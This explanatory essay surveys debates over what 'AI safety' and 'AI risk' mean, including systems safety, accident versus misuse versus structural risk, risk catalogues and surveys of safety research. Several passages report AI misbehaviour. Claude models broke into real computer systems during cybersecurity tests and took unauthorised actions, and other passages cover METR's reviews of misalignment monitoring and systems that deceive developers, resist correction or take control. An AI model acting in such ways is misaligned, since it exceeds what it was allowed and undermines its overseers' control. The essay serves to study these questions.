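Under Guide 51, the answer depends on which risks people accept. If they accept any expected harm up to 0.05, A and B are safe, and nobody can say whether C is. If they also require the probability of a loss above 10,000 units to be below 1 in 100 million, B is unsafe.

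Carmakers can estimate the chance of a crash from billions of miles of driving. There is no record of AI catastrophes to count, so estimates of their probability are much more like the estimate for C. Research that narrows the range of such estimates is valuable even if it doesn't change the system.

### Is safety a property of the model or of the system?

All these definitions assume that somebody has decided what to assess. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that assessing the parts separately is not enough, because accidents can happen when every part works. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its legs set off a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The sensors and the software both behaved as their designers had specified. Leveson therefore treats safety as an *emergent* property,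 meaning a property of the whole system that depends on how its parts interact. The system includes managers and regulators as well as machines.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied Leveson's lessons to AI in a 2022 paper, "System Safety and Artificial Intelligence". Dobbe argues that harm from AI depends on the institutions that use it as well as on the model, so improving the model is not enough to make AI safe. An opinion article from AlgoSoc (2023) criticised that year's AI Safety Summit from a similar point of view, and described it as looking increasingly like "safety washing".

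Hendrycks and Mazeika, who write about existential risk, share the systems view with people who work on present harms. They criticise the habit of looking for a single "root cause", and they count a company's safety culture and competitive pressure among the causes of accidents, as the Uber crash illustrates.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how far work on the newest models has moved from this tradition. Safety engineers traditionally do what the paper calls "downstream" work, assessing a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, they consider the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Researchers on the most advanced AI typically work "upstream", asking whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, regardless of how the model will be used.

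*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known criticism of upstream work. A criminal might ask a chatbot to write an email that tells an office worker about an urgent deadline and asks her to open an attachment. The email contains nothing malicious, because the danger is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model that refused every such request would also have to refuse to write ordinary emails, including most marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model, for example in the scanners that check incoming mail.

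They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Information about pathogens is already on the internet, they say, and a terrorist's main difficulties are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the pathogen. Most questions he would ask are about general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped him.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. Their argument is also mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Given the exceptions, the disagreement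 is smaller than the two titles suggest.

The argument about emails is also weaker for AI agents than for chatbots. A chatbot that writes one email can't see the attachment, but an agent that writes the malicious program, attaches it and sends the email has most of the context it needs to refuse.

Events in 2026 support Cullen's position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the internet. These details suggest a failure of the system around the model, and a properly isolated test environment would have prevented the break-ins. Isolation wouldn't have helped in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute,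 where the testers gave a Claude model internet access on purpose and it still took actions that nobody had authorised. Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models' alignment, including their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Hazards, risks and harms

Safety engineers also distinguish a hazard from the risk it creates. Hendrycks and Mazeika write:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

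The multiplication signs in the equation mean only that the factors interact. A chemical company can reduce the risk from a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (the hazard), building the plant far from a town (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika sort AI research in the same way. Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness research makes systems less vulnerable. In a longer version of the equation, they divide by people's ability to cope afterwards. They note that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI, which makes the risk infinite. This conveys how serious a permanent loss is but doesn't help in comparing options, because halving the hazard still leaves an infinite risk.

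Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, complain that researchers and companies regularly confuse these categories. They work with AIAAIC, which has proposed its own classification of AI harms. They cite a Microsoft list of harms that includes "inadequate fail-safes", though a missing fail-safe harms nobody until something goes wrong. They also cite a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that puts security breaches in the same category as monetary loss, and the first *International AI Safety Report*, which described AIAAIC's list of harms as a list of hazards.

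These mistakes can distort a count of harms. If a missing fail-safe leads to a breach and the breach costs a customer her savings, listing all three as "harms" counts one misfortune three times. The word "risk" can also make existing damage sound hypothetical. With the sentencing tool, the hazard is the biased score, the risk is the chance that a defendant will receive a longer sentence because of it, and the harm is the extra months in prison. A company that speaks only of a "risk of bias" after people have served those months is presenting actual harm as a possibility. Pownall and Kanayama suspect that some companies prefer "risk" for this reason, though they offer no direct evidence of motive.

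Their own definitions need correcting, however. They define risks as "negative impacts that will occur", but many risks never cause harm, and a person who wears a seatbelt all her life may never crash. People make the same complaint in other fields. In *Risk, fara och riskobjekt*, Persson quotes a warning about genetically modified plants that confusing "risk" with "hazard" can cause "considerable hysteria and panic". Persson is less impressed and calls the terminology allegedly important but baffling.

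### Low risk without good safeguards

A laboratory that stores smallpox may have excellent safety procedures and still pose more risk than a badly run bakery. Conversely, a system with poor precautions may be low-risk because it can't do much damage.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks something like this was true of Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that they were very unlikely to be severely misaligned across the board without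 anyone knowing, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if they were misaligned in other ways.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

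METR's review was fairly light, since it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR says that it changed none of its conclusions.

The doubt about detection is the same kind of uncertainty that Möller and his colleagues wanted to include in the concept of safety. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, interprets part of Anthropic's case as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. That can be reasonable, depending on how good the tests are. Suppose an evaluator begins with a 10% suspicion that a model is dangerously misaligned, and her tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch a dangerous model nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers her suspicion to about 1%. If they would catch it only two times in ten, her suspicion falls only to about 8%,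 though she could truthfully report the same result.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR had much more access to private information this time. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic thought this kind of danger might begin once AI had doubled the pace of progress, and believed this had not yet happened. Faster AI research also matters for the October verdict. If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do much, faster research shortens the time it will stay low and gives Anthropic less time to build safeguards that METR would trust.

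## Which dangers does "AI risk" cover?

METR called a risk low in two reviews and named the danger each time, misaligned models in one and faster AI research in the other. When people say only that "AI risk" is low, or alarmingly high, listeners have to guess which dangers they are including.

### Three senses of "AI risk"

Sharkey (2017) distinguished three uses of the phrase in *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*. The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can.

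"An AI risk" is one danger among many, such as fraud with faked voices. Without the article, "AI risk" can mean an amount of danger from any source, as when a minister promises that a new law will reduce it. But some people use "AI risk" only for the danger of a catastrophic accident. If they say that a law against faked voices does nothing about AI risk, a minister who uses the phrase more broadly may think they have misunderstood the law.

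Sharkey thought it inaccurate to use "AI risk" for catastrophic accidents alone. He found accurate uses more common, but many of the main organisations then working on the subject, including MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute, had sometimes used the term this way. He understood the appeal, because the term is short and people who believe that nearly all the danger comes from catastrophic accidents lose little by using it in this sense. This sense is also narrower than Muehlhauser's 2012 definition, which covered extinction caused by AI in any way, including on purpose.

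### The proposal to say "AI accidents"

Sharkey wanted people to say "AI accidents" when they meant accidents. He borrowed his definition of an accident from Amodei and colleagues, and pointed out that accidents can be any size. His examples included a household robot that is told to "cook something for dinner" and cooks the cat, and a sentencing tool that unintentionally learned racist patterns. He also included the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and, at the largest scale, Bostrom's paperclip machine.

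He thought the new term would help with sceptics. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will ever threaten humanity may still worry about car crashes and biased software. When the sceptic hears that "AI risk" is urgent, they reply that people are worrying about the wrong risk, and an observer concludes that the two sides agree about nothing. If both sides talked about accidents, it would be obvious that they agreed about the small ones and disagreed only about how large an accident could get.

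Sharkey also chose "accident" with newcomers in mind, since he assumed that most people begin by thinking of killer robots as science fiction. The word makes it clear that nobody has to be malicious, and newcomers can start from accidents that have already happened. He thought it would help in government meetings too, where an official who raises human extinction may get laughed at, especially by her superiors. An agenda item called "AI accidents" includes the largest accidents unless somebody excludes them. Engineers also need to know which event they are supposed to prevent. They talk about reducing car accidents rather than "car risk", which might include air pollution.

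Commenters on the essay raised several objections. One objected that the term could allow a *motte-and-bailey*, in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged and returns to a bolder one afterwards. Somebody had suggested trying out the term in the next survey of AI researchers. The commenter pointed out that researchers might say they favoured preventing AI accidents while thinking of self-driving cars, and that campaigners could then present the result as support for the ideas of Bostrom and MIRI.

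This is a serious problem for the proposal. A speaker can avoid the trick by saying "accidents, including ones that could kill everybody", but this brings back the idea that sceptics reject and newcomers find far-fetched, so she loses much of the new term's intended benefit.

Other commenters thought "accident" hid the scale of a possible disaster. One suggested "global catastrophic AI accidents" or "permanent loss of control of a hostile AI system", and someone replied that the second phrase sounded like science fiction again. Another commenter said that "AI accidents" made him think of robots bumping into things, and that 90% of robotics research could count as preventing such accidents.

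The most interesting objection was that an accident is a departure from how a system normally works, as when a train comes off the rails. The commenter was worried about AI systems "whose performance itself is fundamentally destructive". The paperclip machine does exactly what its designers built it to do, so the harm it causes isn't an accident in this sense.

Under the definition Sharkey borrowed, the paperclip machine still causes an accident, since its designers didn't want the result. But the definition gives him little support, because he argued for changing the term based on what words suggest to people who haven't read any definitions. If "accident" suggests a one-off malfunction to those people, his argument counts against that word too.

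In 2023, a post called *Proposal* again recommended the term "accident risk" for unaligned AI, by analogy with industrial accidents. It imagines a conversation in which a man tells a friend he is worried about existential risk from AI, and three times she assumes he means misuse. When he says "accident risk" instead, she understands immediately. The post also made the good point that nobody lets a factory skip risk management just because its owner means well or has a brilliant safety plan. An early commenter, who had used the term in a 2018 talk, asked whether it wasn't already in use. Another reply restated the old objection that "accident" implies things go well by default, when with AI the harm may be the default.

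### Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai

Sharkey wanted to stop people using "AI risk" to mean accidents. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the same forums, wanted to make that usage official. Barnett argued about it with Wei Dai, a computer scientist who regularly contributes to LessWrong.

The argument began in January 2020 in the comments on a newsletter by Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher. Shah had summarised interviews with four fairly optimistic researchers, including himself. He estimated about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even if people who specialise in the long-term future did nothing more about it. Dai asked which dangers this optimism covered. That is worth asking about any such estimate, because if "AI risk" means only accidents, a forecast of low AI risk doesn't cover the chance that a dictator will use obedient AI systems to stay in power for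 ever.

Shah replied that he was optimistic about every kind of danger people had proposed. But he had noticed that all four interviewees took "AI risk" to mean a technical accident in which an AI system works against people. He thought this was pretty strong evidence of what the phrase had come to mean, whatever it had meant originally.

The evidence was weaker than he thought, because four people is a small sample and he was one of them. Dai suggested that the others might have just talked about their own specialism. Paul Christiano, another of the four, confirmed that he had. When the interviewer asked why work on AI risk was valuable, he talked almost entirely about alignment because that was his job. Dai had also been using "AI risk" in a broad sense for some time, and nobody had objected before.

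Barnett then wrote that AI risk was "just a shorthand for 'accidental technical AI risk.'" He wanted to leave out deliberate harm and what he called philosophical failures, in which the machine may work perfectly but the people using it are mistaken about what is good. Dai worried, for example, that AI systems might produce wrong but very persuasive moral arguments, and that people who believed them might order their AIs to do terrible things.

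Barnett feared that a broader definition would make conversations unclear. Dai answered that people could use "AI risk" for all existential risk caused by AI and more specific terms for particular kinds. Barnett also feared that the term would become a buzzword, as "the Singularity" had. Dai didn't see how a narrower definition would stop anyone from attaching the term to an unrelated project.

Barnett also thought that journalists would start writing about the *Terminator* films, and that machine-learning researchers would then distrust anybody who used the same words. Dai replied that the story in those films, though unrealistic, is an accidental technical risk that Barnett's definition would include, because nobody in them wanted the defence network to attack humanity. Finally, Barnett worried that if the term "AI risk" covered many different things, outsiders would think all work on it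 equally worthwhile. Dai pointed out that the narrow term had the same fault, since some technical accidents are much more worth preventing than others.

Dai also had his own arguments for the broad sense. Muehlhauser had used it in 2012, in the earliest careful use Dai could find. Current usage was also broad. Dai quoted Zwetsloot and Dafoe as saying that researchers usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, which would make no sense if misuse were not an AI risk. Technical problems are also hard to separate from philosophical ones. Somebody has to choose the goal of a very powerful machine, and Dai saw no reason to decide whether choosing it well is engineering or ethics.

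Barnett said that Dai had "mostly convinced" him, chiefly with the history. He still disliked applying the term to every danger from AI, because he thought that people feel free to hold strong opinions about a philosophical problem but wait to learn more about a technical one. He cited Scott Aaronson, a specialist in quantum computing, who had come closer to the AI-risk community partly because its members had started to publish papers with problems he could imagine working on. That is some evidence that technical papers attract technical people, but it doesn't show that the name of the whole subject has to exclude everything else.

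Dai compared defining "AI risk" as accidental technical risk to defining "apple" as "red apple". Barnett admitted that this was troubling, but noted that "biorisk" doesn't cover the loss of biodiversity or an alien invasion, though both involve living things. Dai replied that "bio" there is short for "bioweapon", as in "bioterrorism", so the term is less irregular than it looks. Barnett accepted this but said he hadn't known it, which showed how easily a listener could misunderstand the term. Dai asked whether Barnett had seen the confusion he feared. Barnett said that outsiders often assumed the danger was neither technical nor accidental, but he wasn't sure that a narrower definition would have prevented this.

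Dai's argument about definitions was much stronger than Shah's, but Shah thought that winning made little difference because only "the ~5 people reading these comments" ended up with two clear terms, "technical accidental AI risk" and "AI-caused x-risk", while everyone else kept using a confusing mixture.

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Barnett and Dai argued about whether to count misuse as well as accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that a definition that includes both still misses a great deal, because both ideas focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved.

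Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On one well-known account, the timetables of Europe's railways were so tightly coordinated that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology could do enormous damage without an accident or misuse.

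A risk is structural to the extent that it would remain if any one person behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". An American engineer can do little about the pressure to build such a weapon, even if she can make it more reliable.

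*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a third category beside accident and misuse. The Uber crash was partly an accident, but the engineers also had a reason to cut corners. If people use a language model to flood the internet with lies, that is misuse, but researchers may have released the model because their careers depended on publishing. Some dangers do arise from incentives alone, without anyone being malicious or incompetent. Companies and armies might hand one decision after another to AI systems because those that refused would fall behind, until people no longer controlled what happened.

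Incentives may contribute to any existential risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of that risk is structural. Krueger (2023) nevertheless wrote, in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, that the large majority of it is structural, and in the next line he recommended *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* as a good introduction. He probably meant that bad incentives play a large part in most of the likely routes to catastrophe, a claim that readers of that introduction could accept.

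Krueger objected mainly to how the terms "accident" and "misuse" assign blame. He thought "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and so excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that someone wanted it to happen. He expected something in between, because he thought most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a small chance of destroying the world for a large personal benefit.

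Several people replied that calling something an "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded like an excuse, since it implies that no particular person or company did wrong, and Krueger agreed that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, mentioned that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still blamed many people. Byrnes wanted to keep the word because newcomers often assume that talk of extinction is about somebody causing it on purpose. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought "accident" sounded too minor, because people also use it for breaking a plate.

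A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* offers a way out. Lawyers, the commenter had learned, distinguish five degrees of fault:

- intent;
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect;
- recklessness, where the person knows that harm might follow;
- negligence, where she should have known;
- accident, where nobody could have expected her to know.

Byrnes uses "accident" for every degree of fault below intent, while Krueger uses it only for the last item on the list, so much of their disagreement is about the word. The list also gives a better description of the Uber engineers. They must have had some idea that switching off the brake was dangerous, so "reckless" seems about right. But explaining why they did it requires looking at the pressure they were under, which a list of degrees of fault leaves out.

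Each narrower usage leaves out some of these dangers. Barnett and Dai were discussing existential risk, so neither counts small accidents.

| Danger | "AI accidents" (Sharkey) | Accidental technical risk (Barnett) | AI-caused existential risk (Dai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car misreads the road and kills someone | Yes | No | No |
| A misaligned system takes permanent control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
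| A dictator uses obedient AI to hold power for ever | No | No | Yes |
| People order an AI to remake society on a mistaken moral theory | No | No | Yes, if the damage is permanent |
| AI makes submarines easy to track, and a frightened government starts a nuclear war | No | No | Only if humanity never recovers |
| Data centres pollute a town's air | No | No | No |

### Official and academic catalogues

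A general catalogue of AI risks can't leave out that much. The largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its *Repository Update* (2025) reports that it began in August 2024 with about 770 categories of risk from 43 published frameworks and had more than 1,700 categories by December 2025.

The repository's risks come from other people's lists, so it is about as broad as the literature. It covers pollution from data centres and what the MIT AI Risk Initiative calls "AI welfare and rights", meaning the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer. Few people who say "AI risk" have this danger *to* AI in mind. Two other subdomains, competition between developers and failures of governance, are causes of harm more than harms, so Pownall and Kanayama's complaint about mixed categories applies here too. The total does not mean that AI can go wrong in 1,700 separate ways, because the frameworks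 often describe the same danger in different words.

The compilers also sort the risks by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system went into use. MIT Sloan reported that 35% of the risks were intentional and 37% unintentional, apparently in the first version, which leaves 28% unclear or unspecified. Restricting "AI risk" to accidents therefore seems to exclude at least a third of the risks researchers have recorded.

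The comparison is imperfect because the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Barnett would classify some harms differently. The Initiative calls a harm intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, including an AI's goal. Harm from a system that deceives its developers to gain power could therefore count as intentional, although Barnett would call it an accident because no human wanted it. The percentages also count entries in a list rather than measuring how likely or severe the harms are, so a danger that appears in twenty frameworks may be less probable than one that appears in two.

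The frameworks disagree about where to put loss of control. One added in December 2025, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Sharkey considers a machine taking over the world the largest of all accidents, but this framework would class it as loss of control. A regulator who asked two experts for plans to prevent "AI accidents" might therefore get one that covered a takeover and one that didn't.

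The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability. The report has "safety" in its title and "risks" in its chapter headings, and the two terms fit together because a government that wants safety needs to know what the risks are. Those risks range from fraud to loss of control, so Bengio and colleagues clearly don't reserve the word "risk" for catastrophes.

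The *International AI Safety Report* covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks. It concentrates on risks that emerge as the most advanced systems become more capable, including those involving biological weapons. A program that only scores defendants for courts is outside its scope, however much harm it does, whereas the MIT repository has a whole domain for discrimination.

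## Should "AI safety" cover every harm or only catastrophes?

AI safety has a limited number of grants, jobs and conference places, so people who work in the field care a lot about what else counts as AI safety. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have made the most detailed case for counting everything that aims to reduce harm. Some of their critics want to limit the term to extinction risks, and others would rather drop it.

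### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three accounts of what makes a research project part of AI safety.

Under the *Safety Conception*, which they defend, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI. This includes research on biased sentencing tools and on machines that escape human control. Under the *Catastrophic Conception*, the field is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the *Engineering Conception*, a project belongs if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

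The Engineering Conception defines AI safety by its engineering methods. It is easy to confuse with the weaker view, held by many researchers, that AI developers should learn from the people who make aircraft safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out how much the definition leaves out. It excludes Bostrom's philosophical argument that machines with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources, and a policy proposal to license models according to the computing power used in training, even though both aim to prevent harm.

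The Safety Conception would also cover only part of AI ethics. For example, whether a government has any right to let a machine decide who receives welfare payments is a question about legitimacy, and it would remain even if the machine never made a mistake. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that such questions don't fit naturally into the language of harm. They also leave out research on using AI to improve people's lives, such as through new forms of political representation. They even leave out some of the research on helping people understand and challenge an algorithm's decision, even though a defendant who successfully challenges a wrong score may spend less time in prison. They soften these exclusions by allowing a project to belong to several fields.

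### What people profess and what they apply

Many AI safety researchers would probably say they already accept the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that people can say they hold one concept but apply another, a distinction they take from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. For example, the members of a club may sincerely describe it as open to everyone and still reject most applicants.

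Their evidence is mainly quotations. Wikipedia's article on AI safety first defined the field by "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" and then added that the field was particularly concerned with existential risks. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues described their subject as making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Sam Bowman's 2022 guide to the field used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced "AGI safety" by warning that humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

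Harding and Kirk-Giannini take Ngo to be describing the whole field. That reading is doubtful, because some people used "AGI safety" to mark off a narrower subject, and Ngo may have been one of them. But this matters less than it seems to, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their argument applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. That is a much bolder claim than one about the word "safety". Krueger, who thinks broad use has diluted "AI safety", could give up that term and keep a separate field called "existential safety", but Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still object to the separate field.

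### The case for the Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what "AI safety" should mean, rather than what it really means. Philosophers call this method *conceptual engineering*. They think a good concept should explain what the field's typical research has in common, and that using the concept should help reduce the harm AI does.

Typical AI safety research ranges from philosophical papers on whether intelligent agents would seek power to technical papers on detecting unusual inputs. The aim of preventing harm describes this mixture better than the aim of preventing catastrophe, because many of the central topics have no special connection with catastrophe. For example, researchers who study how to train a model on people's preferences, or how to stop users from tricking it, mostly experiment on existing models, and their results could apply to small harms or large ones.

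The causes of small and large harms also overlap. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained such things. Some of the proposed catastrophes are larger versions of familiar problems. In one, AI permanently deprives people of political power by undermining democracy, a process that misinformation researchers already study. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think any narrower concept of AI safety would hide connections like these, while a broader one would include projects with no common aim.

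A defender of the Catastrophic Conception can fairly reply that interpretability research (the study of how models work inside) belongs to AI safety whenever its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, just as cancer research includes a lot of ordinary cell biology. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate a similar reply and call the result gatekeeping. Two papers could report the same experiments, they say, but only the one that linked its results to future systems would count as AI safety, and the researchers who made that link would be those who already accepted the Catastrophic Conception.

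But their own definition, the Safety Conception, also classifies papers by their aim. If one team teaches a program to recognise blurred images so that cars hit fewer pedestrians, and another runs the same experiments to sell photo albums, only the first team is doing AI safety under this definition. More people can honestly say that they want to prevent harm than extinction, so the Safety Conception excludes fewer people, but it still excludes them because of their aims.

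To show that their concept would reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the "Safe Scenario", researchers rank projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and politicians choose which experts to consult by how much those experts know about preventing harm. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", only catastrophic harm from future systems counts towards either decision. In the "Engineering Scenario", every harm counts, but researchers prioritise only projects that use engineering methods, and politicians consult only engineers.

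They expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the other two give some useful projects low priority without evaluating them. They add that people who study society may have ideas about catastrophes that engineers would miss, and that technical work is much easier to do and assess on existing systems. They also worry that if safety means only preventing future catastrophe, a company can talk about it constantly while resisting effective regulation.

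Their practical recommendations follow from this picture:

- Researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophic harms should publish and present their work in the same places, and should create new conferences or journals if the existing ones can't take both.
- AI laboratories should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.
- Funders of AI safety should be open to projects that don't present themselves as reducing catastrophic or existential risk.
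- People who study toxic language should follow research on how models work inside, and people who study deception by AI should draw on research about misinformation.

A funder could adopt the third recommendation quickly and cheaply by changing an application form. Merging teams is harder to judge, because the effect depends on who runs the merged team. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) mentions that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team. Such a move could give ethics researchers more influence over products or leave them less time for ethics.

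### Does a definition tell anyone what to fund?

The weakest step in the argument is the one from the Safety Conception to the Safe Scenario. The definition determines which projects count as AI safety, but not how to rank them. A community could accept it and then fund whatever was fashionable, or give every kind of harm an equal share of funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add the ranking by expected harm reduction when they describe the scenario, and most of the benefit comes from that ranking. Researchers who chose projects solely by how much harm they would prevent, and estimated this well, would be likely to prevent a lot of harm.

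A narrow field also need not lead to neglect. Cancer researchers don't study heart disease, but other people do, and health ministries can compare the two. Similarly, a government could fund existential safety, AI ethics and road safety separately and rank them by merit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that governments often don't do this. They argue that officials who want advice on "AI safety" consult the people who go by that name, and everyone else loses influence. This is a plausible claim about how institutions behave, but they give only reasons to expect the effect and don't measure it.

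The opposite worry is that a broad field would neglect rare, extreme harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes could still come first in the Safe Scenario, but would no longer do so automatically. It would have to prevent more harm than other work, and they suspect it wouldn't.

This reply assumes that somebody can make the comparison. Suppose a funder must choose between two projects. One will almost certainly save 100 lives by correcting a hospital's diagnostic program. The other will reduce the chance that AI kills everybody by somewhere between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, the second project saves between 8 and 80,000 lives on average. It saves more than the first if the reduction is greater than one in 80 million, but nobody can estimate the effect of a research grant on human extinction that precisely.

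In practice, the choice would then depend on the funder's habits. If he wants evidence of results, he will choose the hospital, since it can count its patients and nobody can show that an extinction was prevented. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves remark that work on existing systems is easier to assess, which suggests that a ranking "on merit" would gradually favour such work even if no one intended it to. But if the funder also counts everyone who might be born over the next million years, the second project will rank far higher, and the Safe Scenario will look much like the Catastrophic one. The definition of AI safety doesn't settle how much future people count.

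A town council might sensibly keep a separate budget for flood defences so that the money isn't spent on potholes in dry years. The same reasoning supports reserving some money for catastrophic risks from AI. But it doesn't support the Catastrophic Conception, because a field that included every harm could also reserve money for catastrophes.

### What safety papers study

How well each conception fits the existing field is partly a factual question, and "AI Safety for Everyone" is the main attempt to answer it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, finishing on 1 November 2023. After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. They found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, which let them include some work that had never been peer reviewed. They then cut the total to 383 by screening titles and abstracts,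 then whole papers. They excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't include a need for safe AI in their stated motivation, or were useful only in one narrow application.

They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, which the table lists from the most common to the least.

| Type of risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | The system fails on mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data |
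| Lack of monitoring | People can't see how the system reaches its decisions, or don't notice violations of privacy or ethical principles |
| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system needs to do, or build it in an unsuitable way |
| Lack of control enforcement | The system pursues goals that differ from people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | The system does something dangerous while learning by trial and error |
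| Adversarial attacks | Somebody doctors the inputs or the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change and the system doesn't adapt |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent rewrites itself, seizes control of its own reward or resists correction |

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Kasirzadeh (2025) says in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that only "a very small fraction" of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk. Most of the work concerned problems engineers can already observe, such as a classifier that fails when its data are messy.

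Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe, and that it should include people with many motives. They think that tying AI safety to extinction excludes researchers who don't share that concern and misleads the public about the field. They also fear that people who doubt forecasts of extinction will resist safety measures in general.

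The review's search terms affected what it found. A paper had to contain a term for AI and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in its title, abstract or keywords. In machine learning, "robust" often describes a program that copes with bad data, so the search was bound to find many papers on that subject. This probably helps to explain why noise and outliers came first. The search had no terms for fairness, bias or discrimination, so it would have found a study of a biased sentencing tool only if the study happened to use one of the other words. The review is good evidence that much safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it can't show how much research on social harm a broad definition of AI safety would include.

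The date of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search also matters, because it ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Using a narrow definition of safety, Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 at the ten conferences they studied. About 85% of the safety papers in their six-year sample appeared in 2024 or 2025, too late for the earlier search to include.

The review also left out internet forums, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are central to parts of the field. Much of the argument about extinction took place on these forums, so journals and conference proceedings alone give a rather misleading picture of what people in AI safety worry about.

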